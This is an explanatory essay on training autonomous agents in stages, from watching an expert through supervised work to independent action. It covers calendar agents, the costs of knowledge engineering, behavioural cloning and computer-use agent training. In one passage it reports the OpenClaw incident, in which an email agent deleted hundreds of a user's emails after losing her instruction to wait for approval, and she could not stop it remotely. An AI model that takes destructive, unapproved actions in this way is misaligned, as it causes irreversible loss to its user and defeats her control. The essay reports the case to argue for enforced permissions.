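# Training autonomous agents in stages: watching an expert, acting under supervision, working alone

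## What staged training is and where the idea comes from

Staged training prepares a computer program to do a skilled person's work by handing over responsibility in steps. In the Observation phase, the program watches the person and asks questions. In the Supervised phase, it proposes or takes actions, and the person can approve, correct or stop them. In the Independent phase, it acts without anyone checking each action and keeps learning. Apprenticeships follow the same order, and the people who developed the method mostly had apprentices, pupils or secretaries in mind.

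### One assistant in three phases

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992), from the MIT Media Laboratory, described a calendar program that learned how its user answered meeting invitations and gradually took over answering them.

In the Observation phase, she answers every invitation herself by accepting, declining, asking for another time or agreeing to attend part of the meeting. The program stores each invitation with her answer, describing it by thirty-two features of the meeting, any scheduling conflict, and her day and week. It also predicts what she will do. When the prediction is wrong, it can ask her whether it gave too much or too little weight to, say, the person who called the meeting. Nobody has to check the program in this phase because it sends nothing, so a wrong prediction leads at most to a question for her to answer.

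The Supervised phase begins when the program shows her its predictions. For each new invitation it looks up the five most similar ones in its memory, proposes the answer that they favour, and attaches a confidence:

confidence = (1 − (a/p) ÷ (b/q)) × (p + q)/5

Here a is the distance, a measure of unlikeness, to the nearest past invitation that received the predicted answer, and b is the distance to the nearest that received a different one. p is the number of the five matches that are reasonably close and received the predicted answer. q is 1 if any close match received a different answer; otherwise it is 0 and the first bracket counts as 1. If four close matches received the predicted answer, the nearest at distance 2, and one at distance 6 received a different answer, the confidence is 0.92. If only two matches are close, one at distance 4 with the predicted answer and one at distance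 6 with a different answer, the confidence is 0.13.

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, let the user set two thresholds on this number. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the program makes a suggestion, and the professor accepts it or does something else. The program adds her choice to its memory either way. It relies on her to catch its mistakes. Spotting one takes only a glance, but if she approves it without noticing, the wrong reply goes out under her name.

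When the program's confidence is above the higher "do-it" threshold, it replies without asking, and the Independent phase has begun for that kind of invitation. The professor can limit these replies to meetings that are some way off, which leaves time to fix mistakes. The program lists its actions in a report, where she can tell it not to repeat one, and the right answer then becomes a new example. Mistakes are more serious in this phase because the director may have read a refusal before the professor reads the report.

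The user sets the thresholds separately for each kind of action and can require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. The same program may accept routine group meetings on its own while still only suggesting refusals. Phases apply to individual tasks, so one agent can be in several phases at once.

The evidence from the time is thin. Kozierok and Maes tested the scheduler on simulated invitations to a hypothetical group of eight people and recorded how well it predicted the answers. This measured the scheduler's learning, but not how a real professor behaves once she stops watching it.

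The program in this example is an *agent*, which is software that takes in its surroundings and acts on them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines today's agents similarly, adding that they contain at least one AI model. An agent's *policy* is the mapping from the situations it meets to the actions it takes, here from invitations to answers. The professor is the *expert*, the person whose skill the agent is meant to learn. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and her actions in them. When she checks the agent's actions, she is its *supervisor*, and each correction, refusal or takeover is an *intervention*.

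*Supervision* means that someone can intervene while it still matters, even if they don't approve every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving individual steps about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40% of sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though the interruption rate doesn't measure whether people stepped in at the right moments.

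### Teachers, tailors and chip designers

The idea of teaching a machine is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that sixty people might need fifty years to program an adult mind by hand. He suggested writing a program like a child's mind and teaching it instead. He expected to try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

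Turing thought rewards and punishments would not be enough, because a pupil taught only that way can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments allows. He therefore wanted another channel, a language in which the teacher could give orders. He also foresaw a difficulty that supervisors of learning agents still face, which is that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. But Turing's pupil was preparing for a test of conversation rather than to take over a person's job, and the 1950 paper contains no plan for handing work over to the machine.

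Programs that learned on the job arrived in the 1980s. *LEAP* (Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, 1985) presented a "learning apprentice" for designing VLSI chips, which hold very large numbers of transistors on one piece of silicon. LEAP suggested ways of breaking a circuit down into parts. An engineer who disliked a suggestion did the step by hand, and the program took that step as a training example, so its examples came from the engineer's ordinary work. It used its knowledge of circuits to work out why the engineer's solution was correct, then derived a general rule from the explanation. In the terms used here, LEAP started in the Supervised phase, with enough rules to make proposals, and learned from interventions. *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85* (Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins) reviewed the 31 machine learning papers at that year's international AI conference and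 listed learning apprentices among the topics that received the most attention.

The fullest account of the three-part order, *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Newman, 1987), is about human pupils. It draws on the anthropologist Jean Lave's study of a tailoring shop in West Africa, and calls the master's side of the process modelling, coaching and fading. The apprentice watches the master do the whole job many times, then attempts it with reminders and help, which the master gradually reduces to an occasional hint. Lave hypothesised that watching gives apprentices a picture of the whole task before they first attempt it, which later helps them understand the master's corrections. If so, an apprentice who skips the watching learns less from the coaching.

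Most of a mathematician's work can't be watched the way a tailor's can, so Collins and colleagues wanted teachers to show their thinking and give pupils more than finished answers to imitate. The calendar program has the same problem. It can record that the professor declined a meeting, but none of the thirty-two features records her reason, perhaps a quarrel with the organiser.

They called the comparison suggestive rather than exact, and they disliked that the day's orders determine what an apprentice in a real workshop practises. An agent that learns from normal work has the same limitation. For example, it sees many weekly group meetings but hardly ever an invitation from the university president.

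There is some early evidence that the sequence itself helps. In the experiments reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), demonstrations followed by interventions produced a better policy than demonstrations alone, with the same total amount of human interaction. This supports adding a Supervised phase to an Observation phase, but it does not rule out that another order would work as well.

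### Skill and permission

As the professor's program improves, she lets it do more, so its capability and autonomy increase together, though they don't have to. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a decision the developer makes separately from the agent's capability. They rank agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has much less autonomy than a program that can only do arithmetic but runs unwatched in the background all day.

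A test score is not enough to decide how much freedom an agent should have, although *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. An agent can become more skilled without any reduction in oversight, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that it gains autonomy only as outside direction and oversight become rarer or weaker.

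Employers have long distinguished between what people are able to do and what they are allowed to do. An engineer who is fully able to do a job may still need someone to sign off on it, and hospitals give trainee doctors more responsibility in stages. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to AI systems at the oil company ExxonMobil. They grade what a system can do on one five-step scale and what it may do on another, and the capability grade normally limits how high the permission grade can be.

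One of their systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could carry out the whole repair if given a goal, but a person watches it and approves the consequential steps because a careless repair can corrupt data that other systems use. Another helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company allows it only to advise because nobody can correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Either system can gain or lose permission without a new assessment of its skill. Zheng and colleagues give no figures on errors before and after using the method, so the two cases illustrate it but don't show how much harm it prevents.

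In those cases people held an agent back on purpose, but permission can also lag behind skill because users are slow to extend it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across releases of new models. Skill alone doesn't easily explain this, because the length should then have jumped with each release. Anthropic, which sells the product, concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. It concedes that the length of a stretch is an imperfect measure, since users may have brought bigger jobs.

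Giving an agent more permission than its skill justifies does more harm than giving it too little. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails this way in February 2026. According to TechBriefly (2026), an agent called OpenClaw had worked well for weeks on a test inbox where little was at stake. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The larger inbox had triggered what LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* calls "compaction", in which agent software condenses its record of the conversation to make room for more. Dataconomy reports that this removed her instruction to wait for approval.

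Yue had told the agent it did not have permission to delete, but its access had allowed it to do so all along. An instruction that exists only in the agent's working text lasts only as long as that text. If the agent's access had allowed reading but not deletion, that limit would have survived the compaction.

### Where the apprentice comparison breaks down

Turing imagined the child machine as a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Maes and Kozierok also gave their agent minimal background knowledge. A large language model, by contrast, starts with extensive general knowledge learned from an enormous quantity of text. It can already explain what a thesis committee is and word a polite refusal. It lacks local knowledge, such as that a particular professor keeps Fridays free or that the director's "optional" meetings are not really optional.

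That shortens the Observation phase and makes it tempting to leave it out. Some current products start with a suggestion and a button. In Google Chat, Google's Gemini model proposes times and attendees, and the user schedules the meeting with one click (GadgetBond, *Google Chat adds one-click meeting scheduling with Gemini*, 2026). ChatGPT can now schedule and update calendar events from details in a user's email (AppleInsider, *ChatGPT can now manage your iCloud Calendar and iCloud emails*, 2026). This is convenient, but a supervisor can tell from a human novice's clumsy first efforts that the work needs close checking, whereas a fluent agent can write just as well when it is wrong about the user's schedule.

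Unlike a human apprentice, a trained agent can also be copied, so a firm that trains one can run a thousand. The training then costs very little per copy, but any fault in it appears in every copy, possibly at the same time. Copying also allows trials that no person would sit through. For example, a supervisor can give an agent the same awkward invitation a hundred times with small changes. The supervisor can also keep last month's version in case the new one is worse.

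The comparison with apprenticeship is weakest in how things go wrong. People promote apprentices by extrapolating from their earlier work. Someone who has handled small accounts well for a month will probably not wreck a large one. This works tolerably well because people have long experience of how others learn and make mistakes. A human secretary might misjudge a letter, but would be unlikely to forget the one standing order because there was more mail. Yue's agent did forget it on a larger inbox, and weeks of good work on the small inbox had not exposed the problem because the small inbox never triggered the process that failed. Anyone moving an agent from trial to real work has to ask what differs between the two, including details as simple as the number of messages.

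## Whether to teach the agent or write the knowledge down

The older way to give a program an expert's skill is *knowledge engineering*, in which someone draws out what the expert knows and writes it by hand as rules, concepts or instructions for a machine. Most of the cost comes before the program does anything useful, and much of it is for engineers. Teaching usually costs less at the start, but it takes up the expert's time for as long as she has to check the agent's work. Anyone choosing between the two methods needs to estimate the cost of each, including the expert's time.

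### From interview to rule

Suppose an engineer wants to write rules for the professor's calendar program instead of letting it learn from her. He interviews her about how she answers invitations, and may ask her to think aloud while she goes through last month's. She says she keeps Fridays free unless the director calls a meeting. He sorts her remarks, notices that two of them conflict, and asks her which takes priority. Then he writes rules the program can run, such as "if the meeting is on a Friday and the organiser is not the director, decline."

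Leu and Abbass (2018), in *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods*, found that researchers broadly agree that knowledge acquisition has three main stages, although they name them differently. In Nancy Cooke's version, elicitation collects the expert's account, explication sorts it, and formalisation turns it into a computer model. Researchers agree less on how to carry out the stages. Manuals and records can supply part of the knowledge, though Cooke wanted engineers to verify it with human experts.

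The engineer then tests the rules on invitations that the professor has already answered. The program declines a thesis defence on a Friday, and the professor remembers that she always goes to those. For each exception, the engineer has to add a rule and check that it doesn't conflict with the earlier ones. Once the program is in use, somebody has to edit the rules whenever changes such as a director retiring or a new timetable make them out of date.

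Formalising knowledge takes much longer when the program also has to work with the meanings of words. A group now at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, led by Sergei Nirenburg and Marjorie McShane, spent three decades building an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts, for a system called OntoAgent. Its dictionary entry for the verb "bake" points to the concept PREPARE-FOOD, which requires a human preparer and a foodstuff. The entry narrows the foodstuff to baked goods and names an oven as the instrument. The ontology has about 9,000 concepts, with an average of 16 properties each, and the dictionary has about 30,000 word senses, according to *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026).

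People who built expert systems, programs that apply an expert's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, faced this labour when they moved from demonstrations to industrial use. They could reuse the software that applied the rules, but for each new subject they had to get the rules from busy specialists. This problem became known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

Writing down an expert's knowledge is difficult partly because the knowledge must be passed on twice. In *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain*, van Lent and Laird describe how the expert teaches the engineer, who then encodes what he has understood. They add that for skills such as flying a plane or riding a bike, the expert may be unable to describe the relevant knowledge at all. Longer interviews don't necessarily uncover this *tacit knowledge*, which an expert can use but cannot readily put into words.

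### What hand-built knowledge has cost

The best-known attempt to write down a very large body of knowledge is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense. In *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), Lenat estimated that the project had so far taken a person-century and produced about a million hand-written axioms. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about twelve minutes per axiom, so the work took so long because there were so many axioms to write.

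Maintaining written rules can take as much work as writing them. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which components a customer's computer order needed. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. A company that keeps bringing out new computers can hardly avoid such changes, however well its engineers wrote the first version.

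TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated aircraft for US military training, is a more successful case. Its developers started in 1992, and in a 1997 exercise it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999, *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*). The following year it flew more than 200 sorties in five days alongside people in cockpit simulators. One human pilot who had lost his flight leader followed a TacAir-Soar aircraft for some distance by mistake.

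The developers also had to do more work to show that the behaviour was right. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes links from the rules to the doctrine, documents and expert interviews behind them. Experts also evaluated the program's flying, and when they wanted a better view of what it had taken into account, the developers built a new display. Michael van Lent, who tried to automate this kind of work, said the main expense was getting knowledge out of experts and encoding it. His judgement comes from the abstract of a talk announced in Klavins's *AI Seminar* (2000), and he was presenting a competing method.

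Developers of tutoring software count the hours of work behind each hour of instruction. *Example Tracing Tutors* (Aleven, 2025) gives the usual estimates as 200 to 300 hours. The 200-hour figure fits two successful mathematics tutors in which programmers had written rules for solving the problems. Aleven compares these with tutors built by demonstration, which require no programming. The tutor's author solves a problem on the screen, marks other acceptable routes to the answer, and then uses a spreadsheet to produce many similar problems.

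Four larger projects of this kind took 107, 87, 85 and 48 hours of development per hour of instruction, which is between just under half and three-quarters less than the 200-hour figure. They could also use cheaper staff, since Aleven estimates that programmers with doctorates in AI cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as non-programmers. The claim that demonstration is four to eight times as cost-effective combines these two savings. It dates from 2009, and Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2014) repeated it.

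That claim is generous. Projects that produced an hour of instruction or less saved no time, probably because they ended before the authors had made up the time spent getting started. The hours also leave out the time toolmakers spent on general improvements to their software during the projects. Aleven acknowledges that the older tutors may have gone through more rounds of revision, so the comparison could be between products of different quality. The figures still support teaching by demonstration when the body of work is large enough to make up for the start-up time.

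### Where the labour goes instead

Nirenburg and McShane's group accepts that building knowledge by hand takes a lot of work but denies that learning from data avoids that work. McShane (2017), in *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems*, calls this bottleneck a scapegoat. Supervised learning trains a program on examples that people have labelled with the right answers, so people who would have written dictionaries annotate texts instead. When the results stop improving, developers ask for more or better annotations.

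McShane, English and Nirenburg (2021), in *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence*, add that time and money limit annotators to the simplest features of language. They give the harder example of a person who ate a piece of cake but didn't like "the icing". To understand this, a program needs to know that cakes have icing, and they argue that annotated texts would not teach it such things. Large language models have since learned a great deal of this from text that nobody annotated for the purpose, so the technical objection is now much weaker, though the objection about labour has held up better.

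Annotation is extra work, but a demonstration can be a by-product of work the expert would do anyway, as it was for Maes and Kozierok's calendar program. Somebody still has to decide what the program records. In van Lent and Laird's system, an engineer had to write the vocabulary for describing the aircraft and its surroundings. They tested it with a vocabulary borrowed from the TacAir-Soar project, and the "expert" it watched was also a version of TacAir-Soar. The system learned nine rules, eight of them reasonable, but it relied on years of engineering by other people.

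Taught skills need upkeep too. In an earlier experiment, a program learned to fly a simulated Cessna from 30 recorded flights by a human pilot. The first attempts failed until the researchers divided the flight into seven stages. The program then flew more smoothly than the pilot it had copied, but what it had learned no longer applied once the flight plan or the type of aircraft changed. If an engineer had written a rule for each manoeuvre instead, adapting the program might have taken only a few edits.

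Language models could also reduce the work of writing knowledge by hand. Nirenburg and colleagues set out to test this in 2026. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4.5 their ontology, their dictionary, 1,780 validated examples of sentence meanings, and a description of how experienced knowledge engineers make decisions. The source text was a set of instructions for replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. OntoAgent's language software processed the text first and flagged what it could not interpret: six unknown words, two known words in unfamiliar senses, and the phrase "power panel", whose parts it recognized but had combined wrongly.

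For "holder", the model searched for a concept that could be the place where someone inserts a fuse. It chose CONTAINER and added that the thing is used for holding. It found no suitable concept for "power panel", so it proposed a new one, a kind of device that has circuit breakers and a door and distributes electricity. The model produced nine dictionary entries and two new concepts in total, and all of them passed the automatic checks.

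Those checks test only whether an entry is consistent with the ontology, so a false entry can pass. The entry for "fuse", for instance, uses the existing concept CIRCUIT-BREAKER with an added constraint. An electrician resets a breaker but throws away a blown fuse, and the entry could pass whether or not the constraint captured that difference. Nirenburg and colleagues want people to validate entries instead of writing them. Their experiment makes that look feasible, but they did not measure accuracy at scale or compare the time and effort with those of a human knowledge engineer, so it does not establish that validating is less work. The experiment also started from an ontology that had taken three decades to build. That ontology was about the same size in 2026 as McShane had reported in 2017, which suggests that such a resource grows slowly by hand, although the group may have spent those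 years on other parts of the system.

AI companies now pay many experts to carry out sample tasks, write criteria for grading a model's attempts, and help build practice environments, which are mock workplaces where a model can try a task repeatedly and receive a score. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. An experienced professional needs about seven hours for the average task, so doing each one once takes more than 9,000 hours. Both are tests, but training uses the same kind of material.

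Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying those experts more than $1.5 million a day, at about $85 an hour on average. That would buy about 17,000 hours of expert work a day from one supplier. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments within a year.

This money buys general skill, and the developer can spread the cost over all its customers. A firm that uses the agent must still supply the local knowledge, often in long instruction files. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai et al., 2025) studied 2,303 such files for programming agents and found that developers add to them often and in small steps, much as they maintain configuration code. Writing these files is knowledge engineering in ordinary English, and it requires the same upkeep.

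### The break-even point

Teaching pays when

F + w × (D + S + C) < E + M

On the left, w is the cost of an hour of the expert's time. D, S and C are the hours she spends on demonstration, supervision and correction over the agent's working life. F is the cost of the engineering that teaching requires, such as connecting the agent to the firm's systems and deciding what it records. On the right, E is the cost of engineering the knowledge by hand, including the expert's hours in interviews, and M is the cost of maintaining that knowledge over the same period.

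Suppose a retailer receives 30,000 refund requests a year and wants a program to answer them for three years. All the numbers here are assumptions, though two are based on figures given above. An expert's hour costs $50 and an engineer's $100, which is the top of Aleven's range for the difference in pay. Writing the rules takes 600 engineer hours and 100 expert hours. A quarter of the rules change each year, half XCON's rate, and replacing a rule takes as much engineering time as writing it did.

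Teaching the agent takes engineers 200 hours to set up, and experts spend another 200 hours demonstrating the work and answering questions. Checking a reply takes one minute. One reply in 25 is wrong, and correcting it takes five minutes.

| Assumed cost over three years | Hand-written rules | Taught agent, every reply checked | Taught agent, one reply in ten checked after the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
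| Engineering | $65,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Maintenance | $45,000 | – | – |
| Demonstration | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Supervision | – | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Correction | – | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | **$110,000** | **$120,000** | **$66,000** |

With these numbers, supervision and correction together cost $1 for each reply the expert checks. Teaching also has fixed costs of $30,000, so it costs the same as writing the rules if she checks 80,000 replies. If she checks all 90,000, hiring the engineer is cheaper. If she checks every reply in the first year and a tenth of them after that, teaching saves $44,000.

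If the agent doesn't improve, 2,160 wrong replies that she no longer reads will reach customers in the second and third years. If each one costs the retailer more than about $20, the $44,000 saving disappears. Hand-written rules also produce mistakes, so the retailer should count only the agent's additional ones. Even so, the decision depends more on the agent's error rate after the first year than on the price of teaching it, and nobody knows that rate at the start.

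The example also assumes that ordinary corrections keep the agent up to date when the refund policy changes. After a large change, the expert might have to demonstrate again and go back to checking every reply, which would strengthen the case for written rules.

### When hand-written rules win

Rules are usually the best choice for stable work that people can specify completely and that is the same for every user, such as calculating sales tax. The authorities have already written the specification, it changes on announced dates, and one program works for every shop in the country. The task involves no tacit knowledge, so an agent that learned it from examples would need checking for no benefit.

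Sharing matters because the two sides of the inequality grow differently. If ten retailers of the same size have an identical refund policy, they can split the cost of one $110,000 set of rules. They could also copy one taught agent, but checking all of its replies in the first year would cost $300,000. If each retailer has its own policy and the engineer has to start afresh every time, ten sets of rules cost $1.1 million and ten taught agents cost $660,000. A calendar program is an extreme case of the second situation, since every professor has her own policy and has probably never written it down.

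Military flying varies far more than sales tax, but it has written doctrine, which helps explain how TacAir-Soar's developers got so far writing its knowledge by hand. In one demonstration, a human pilot led a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice. The wingman had drifted out of sight, and when the pilot ordered it to turn, it kept its course and asked for an authentication code, as the procedures required for an unknown directive. The developers could trace this behaviour to a written procedure. If they had taught the agent from examples, they might have had to guess which ones produced it.

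Teaching isn't always the better choice for complicated work, either. Aleven still preferred rule-based tutors for some kinds of problem, if people were available who could write the rules. One was computer programming, where a correct answer is a complex structure. An author can't demonstrate every acceptable program, but a modest set of rules may cover them all. The others were problems whose intermediate goals vary unpredictably or whose steps have subtle constraints on their order.

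Many jobs contain both kinds of work, so it is better to choose task by task. The retailer could write rules for the legal refund deadline and for how much the agent may pay out without approval, and teach the agent to judge whether a customer's story about a broken kettle is plausible. The rules take little work to write and maintain because they are few and rarely change. If the payment system enforces them, they also hold when the agent has learned something wrong.

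## Letting the agent watch an expert

A retailer that wants an agent to judge refund claims for broken kettles can begin the Observation phase by recording the clerks who judge them now. The procedure is much the same for a robot or a phone assistant.

### Recording, cutting and testing

The retailer first decides whom the agent will watch and on which cases. Watching several clerks gives the agent a wider range of examples than watching one. But if the clerks decide the same kind of case differently, the agent learns a blend of their habits, so the retailer should settle such disagreements before the agent starts watching. The choice of cases matters as much. An agent that watches only the first week of January, when there are many unwanted gifts and few warranty disputes, will learn little about warranties.

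Next, the retailer records each situation and the action the clerk took in it. The record has to include whatever she used to decide. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing. Its developers stored the app's name with each screenshot, because pages in different apps can look so alike that a model given only the screenshot may take an action that suits a different app. At a refund desk, the record could be missing an order history that the clerk keeps open on a second screen.

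Some recordings show the situations an expert faced but not the actions the expert took. A training video, for example, may show a form before and after a change, but not the keys the clerk pressed. *Human–agent transfer from observations* (Banerjee and Racharla, 2020) infers the missing actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action that turned one situation into the next. The learner first acts in the environment and stores each situation, the action it took and the situation that followed. It trains the model on these examples, then uses it to label every step of the expert's recording with a probable action. It repeats the labelling as it gathers more experience.

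In benchmark tests, a learner trained with inferred labels got some of the benefit of having the expert's real actions. The method needs somewhere safe to experiment, such as a copy of the refund system with invented customers. Actions are also hard to infer when they have no visible effect, or when two different actions have the same effect.

Long recordings then need cutting into pieces. Xiaomi's developers split a request such as finding a product and adding it to the basket into four steps: opening the app, searching, selecting the item and adding it. They also cut some demonstrations in the middle and trained on the rest, because users often ask for help halfway through a task.

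Finally, the retailer trains the agent on most of the cases and tests it on the rest. It should hold out whole cases, because neighbouring steps of one refund are so similar that an agent could pass by remembering the steps it saw in training. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of agents for desktop and web software, groups related documents, websites and task templates before splitting the data, to keep near-copies of test cases out of the training set.

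### What the training optimises

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the situation, using demonstrations alone. It looks for the policy that makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log πθ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of recorded steps. At step i, sᵢ is the situation and aᵢ is the expert's action. θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the model, and πθ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that a policy with those numbers gives to that action. Σᵢ means adding over all the steps, and each step adds the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If a clerk approved a refund and the policy gave "approve" a probability of 90%, that step adds about 0.1. At 1%, it would add about 4.6. Training adjusts θ a little at a time to lower the average, which is the sum divided by N.

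When the agent is a language model, its action is a piece of text. Xiaomi's agent writes a short passage of reasoning, then an action such as a tap. The model predicts each *token*, a word or fragment of a word, from the user's instruction, the recent history, the current screenshot and the tokens before it. Its developers apply the same loss to every token.

The formula does not account for an action's effects on customers or money. If a policy gives the clerk's action a probability of 60%, its loss is the same whether the other 40% is on a slightly larger refund or on closing the customer's account. The loss also averages only over situations the expert reached, which causes the best-known failure of behavioural cloning.

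### How errors multiply

A cloned policy can match the expert on 99% of held-out steps and still do badly in use. The held-out steps also come from the expert, so each one starts from a situation that her earlier actions produced. In use, the agent has to work from situations produced by its own actions. If it opens the wrong customer's order, the recordings may never show a clerk working from there, so the agent is more likely to make a second error, which takes it further from anything it has seen. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it meets, caused here by the agent's own actions.

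Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average rate at which the agent departs from the expert's choice in the situations that the expert reaches. Then

agent's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

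An agent with a 1% error rate at every step of a 100-step task has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of a flawless run. The bound on extra failures is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so the agent could fail at every step. This can happen even when the average error rate is only 1%. An agent that always gets the first step wrong but would copy the expert perfectly at the other 99 has that average, and if it cannot recover from its first mistake, it fails at all 100 steps.

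Most agents will do better than that. If the chance of a first mistake is 1% at every step and the agent never recovers, it loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average. Halving the error rate reduces the loss to about 22 steps. If the agent keeps the 1% error rate but recovers immediately each time, it loses only one step on average, so teaching recovery can help much more than improving accuracy on the expert's path.

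Grollman and Jenkins, in *Learning Robot Soccer from Demonstration*, saw this drift in a Sony robot dog that was learning to approach a ball. After a successful demonstration, they moved the ball and let the robot act. It kept getting into situations outside its training, where it failed to slow down or bob its head. The user had to switch the teaching program back on to correct it. The DAgger method makes such corrections systematic by having the expert label the situations the learner gets into. This labeling belongs to the Supervised phase.

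### Apprentices that decide when to stop watching

Costa and Botelho (2014), in *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images*, built apprentice programs that learn by watching expert programs and decide when they have watched enough. Each expert publishes a description of its sensors and possible actions, along with a history of *snapshots*. A snapshot pairs an action with the conditions the expert perceived when it chose that action, so the apprentice can learn even from actions that have no visible effect.

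The apprentice stores the snapshots in a tree that preserves their order and uses two methods to propose an action. The recall method finds the stored step most like the apprentice's last one and looks at what the expert did next. The classification method ignores the order and looks for the most similar conditions anywhere in memory. Each proposal has a reliability between 0 and 1, which the apprentice multiplies by a weight that reflects how well the method has done so far. It picks the proposal with the highest product.

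While it watches, the apprentice compares its own proposal with what the expert did. A match raises its overall confidence by the reliability of the proposal, and a mismatch lowers it by the same amount, so a mistake it was sure about lowers its confidence more. When its confidence passes an upper threshold, it stops watching and starts acting. It goes back to watching if its confidence falls below a lower threshold or if it makes a run of mistakes in unfamiliar conditions.

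The best settings in the main test were 15 for the upper threshold and 10 for the lower. A low upper threshold let the apprentice start before it knew enough, while a high one kept it watching when it could have been working. When the two thresholds were too close together, the slightest error sent it back.

The task in that test was to show numbers from one to five in sign language on a virtual hand, and to reset the source of the numbers whenever the source stopped. When the apprentice received the same sequence of numbers as its experts, it watched for about 200 of the 4,000 steps and then made no mistakes. It may have watched for fewer steps, since it executed 3,905 actions on average, which leaves 95 steps for watching.

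When its numbers came in a different sequence, the apprentice first watched for about 300 steps, and roughly 90% of its actions were then correct. The average over 100 runs was 93%, but results varied considerably depending on which experts the apprentice happened to watch.

This world is easy to learn because it has at most 320 situations (five numbers × 32 hand positions × two source states), and the snapshots contain exactly the information the expert acted on. With a human expert, there is no guarantee that a recording would capture exactly that information. Even so, a change in the order of events introduced errors.

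The apprentice also judges itself less reliably once it starts work. Without a teacher, it lowers its confidence only when an action fails to run properly. If the payments went through, an agent handling refunds could keep paying the wrong customers without ever deciding that it needed to watch the expert again.

Watching still saved a lot of time compared with trial and error. In a second test, the programs had to drive an underpowered car up a hill by rocking it back and forth. The apprentice reached the top on its first attempt, while a program that learned only from a reward for reaching the top needed 105.

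### Learning to use a computer from recorded work

Developers of computer-use agents now train them on much larger collections of recorded work, much of it produced by other models. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes training data from both people and models. For common tasks, such as finding a route or changing the autoplay setting in a video app, human annotators carry out each request on real devices in several equivalent ways. For less common tasks, people map the functions of each app and a language model writes requests that use them. Another company's agent, described only as closed-source, then carries out the requests.

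A second model checks the agent's work one subtask at a time, and the developers keep a record only if every subtask is complete. They compared the model's verdicts with human spot-checks on 320 records and found 94% agreement. That is enough to remove many failures, but some bad demonstrations probably remain.

Runs filtered for success contain few examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it. Xiaomi's developers therefore add corrected failures and demonstrations of recovery. They also look for repeated actions, such as tapping repeatedly while a page loads. They keep the repetitions in the history that the model reads but don't train it to produce them, so it learns from the step that got past the obstacle.

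The developers then train the model in three stages. The first is behavioural cloning on all the records. The second is reinforcement learning (training by reward) on single responses, where automatic checks penalise faults such as an invalid action or reasoning that doesn't match the action. In the third, the model attempts whole tasks and learns from the outcomes. The finished agent completed 72.0% of the 100 tasks in the developers' own test, which uses 14 commercial apps on physical phones.

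NorthCUA, from the Shanghai company Qiji Zhifeng, gets its demonstrations from agents working on isolated practice computers. Before the agents started, the developers collected tens of thousands of requests and task ideas from forums, wikiHow and help pages, and built the files and software needed to attempt the tasks. People also reviewed the tasks used for reinforcement learning.

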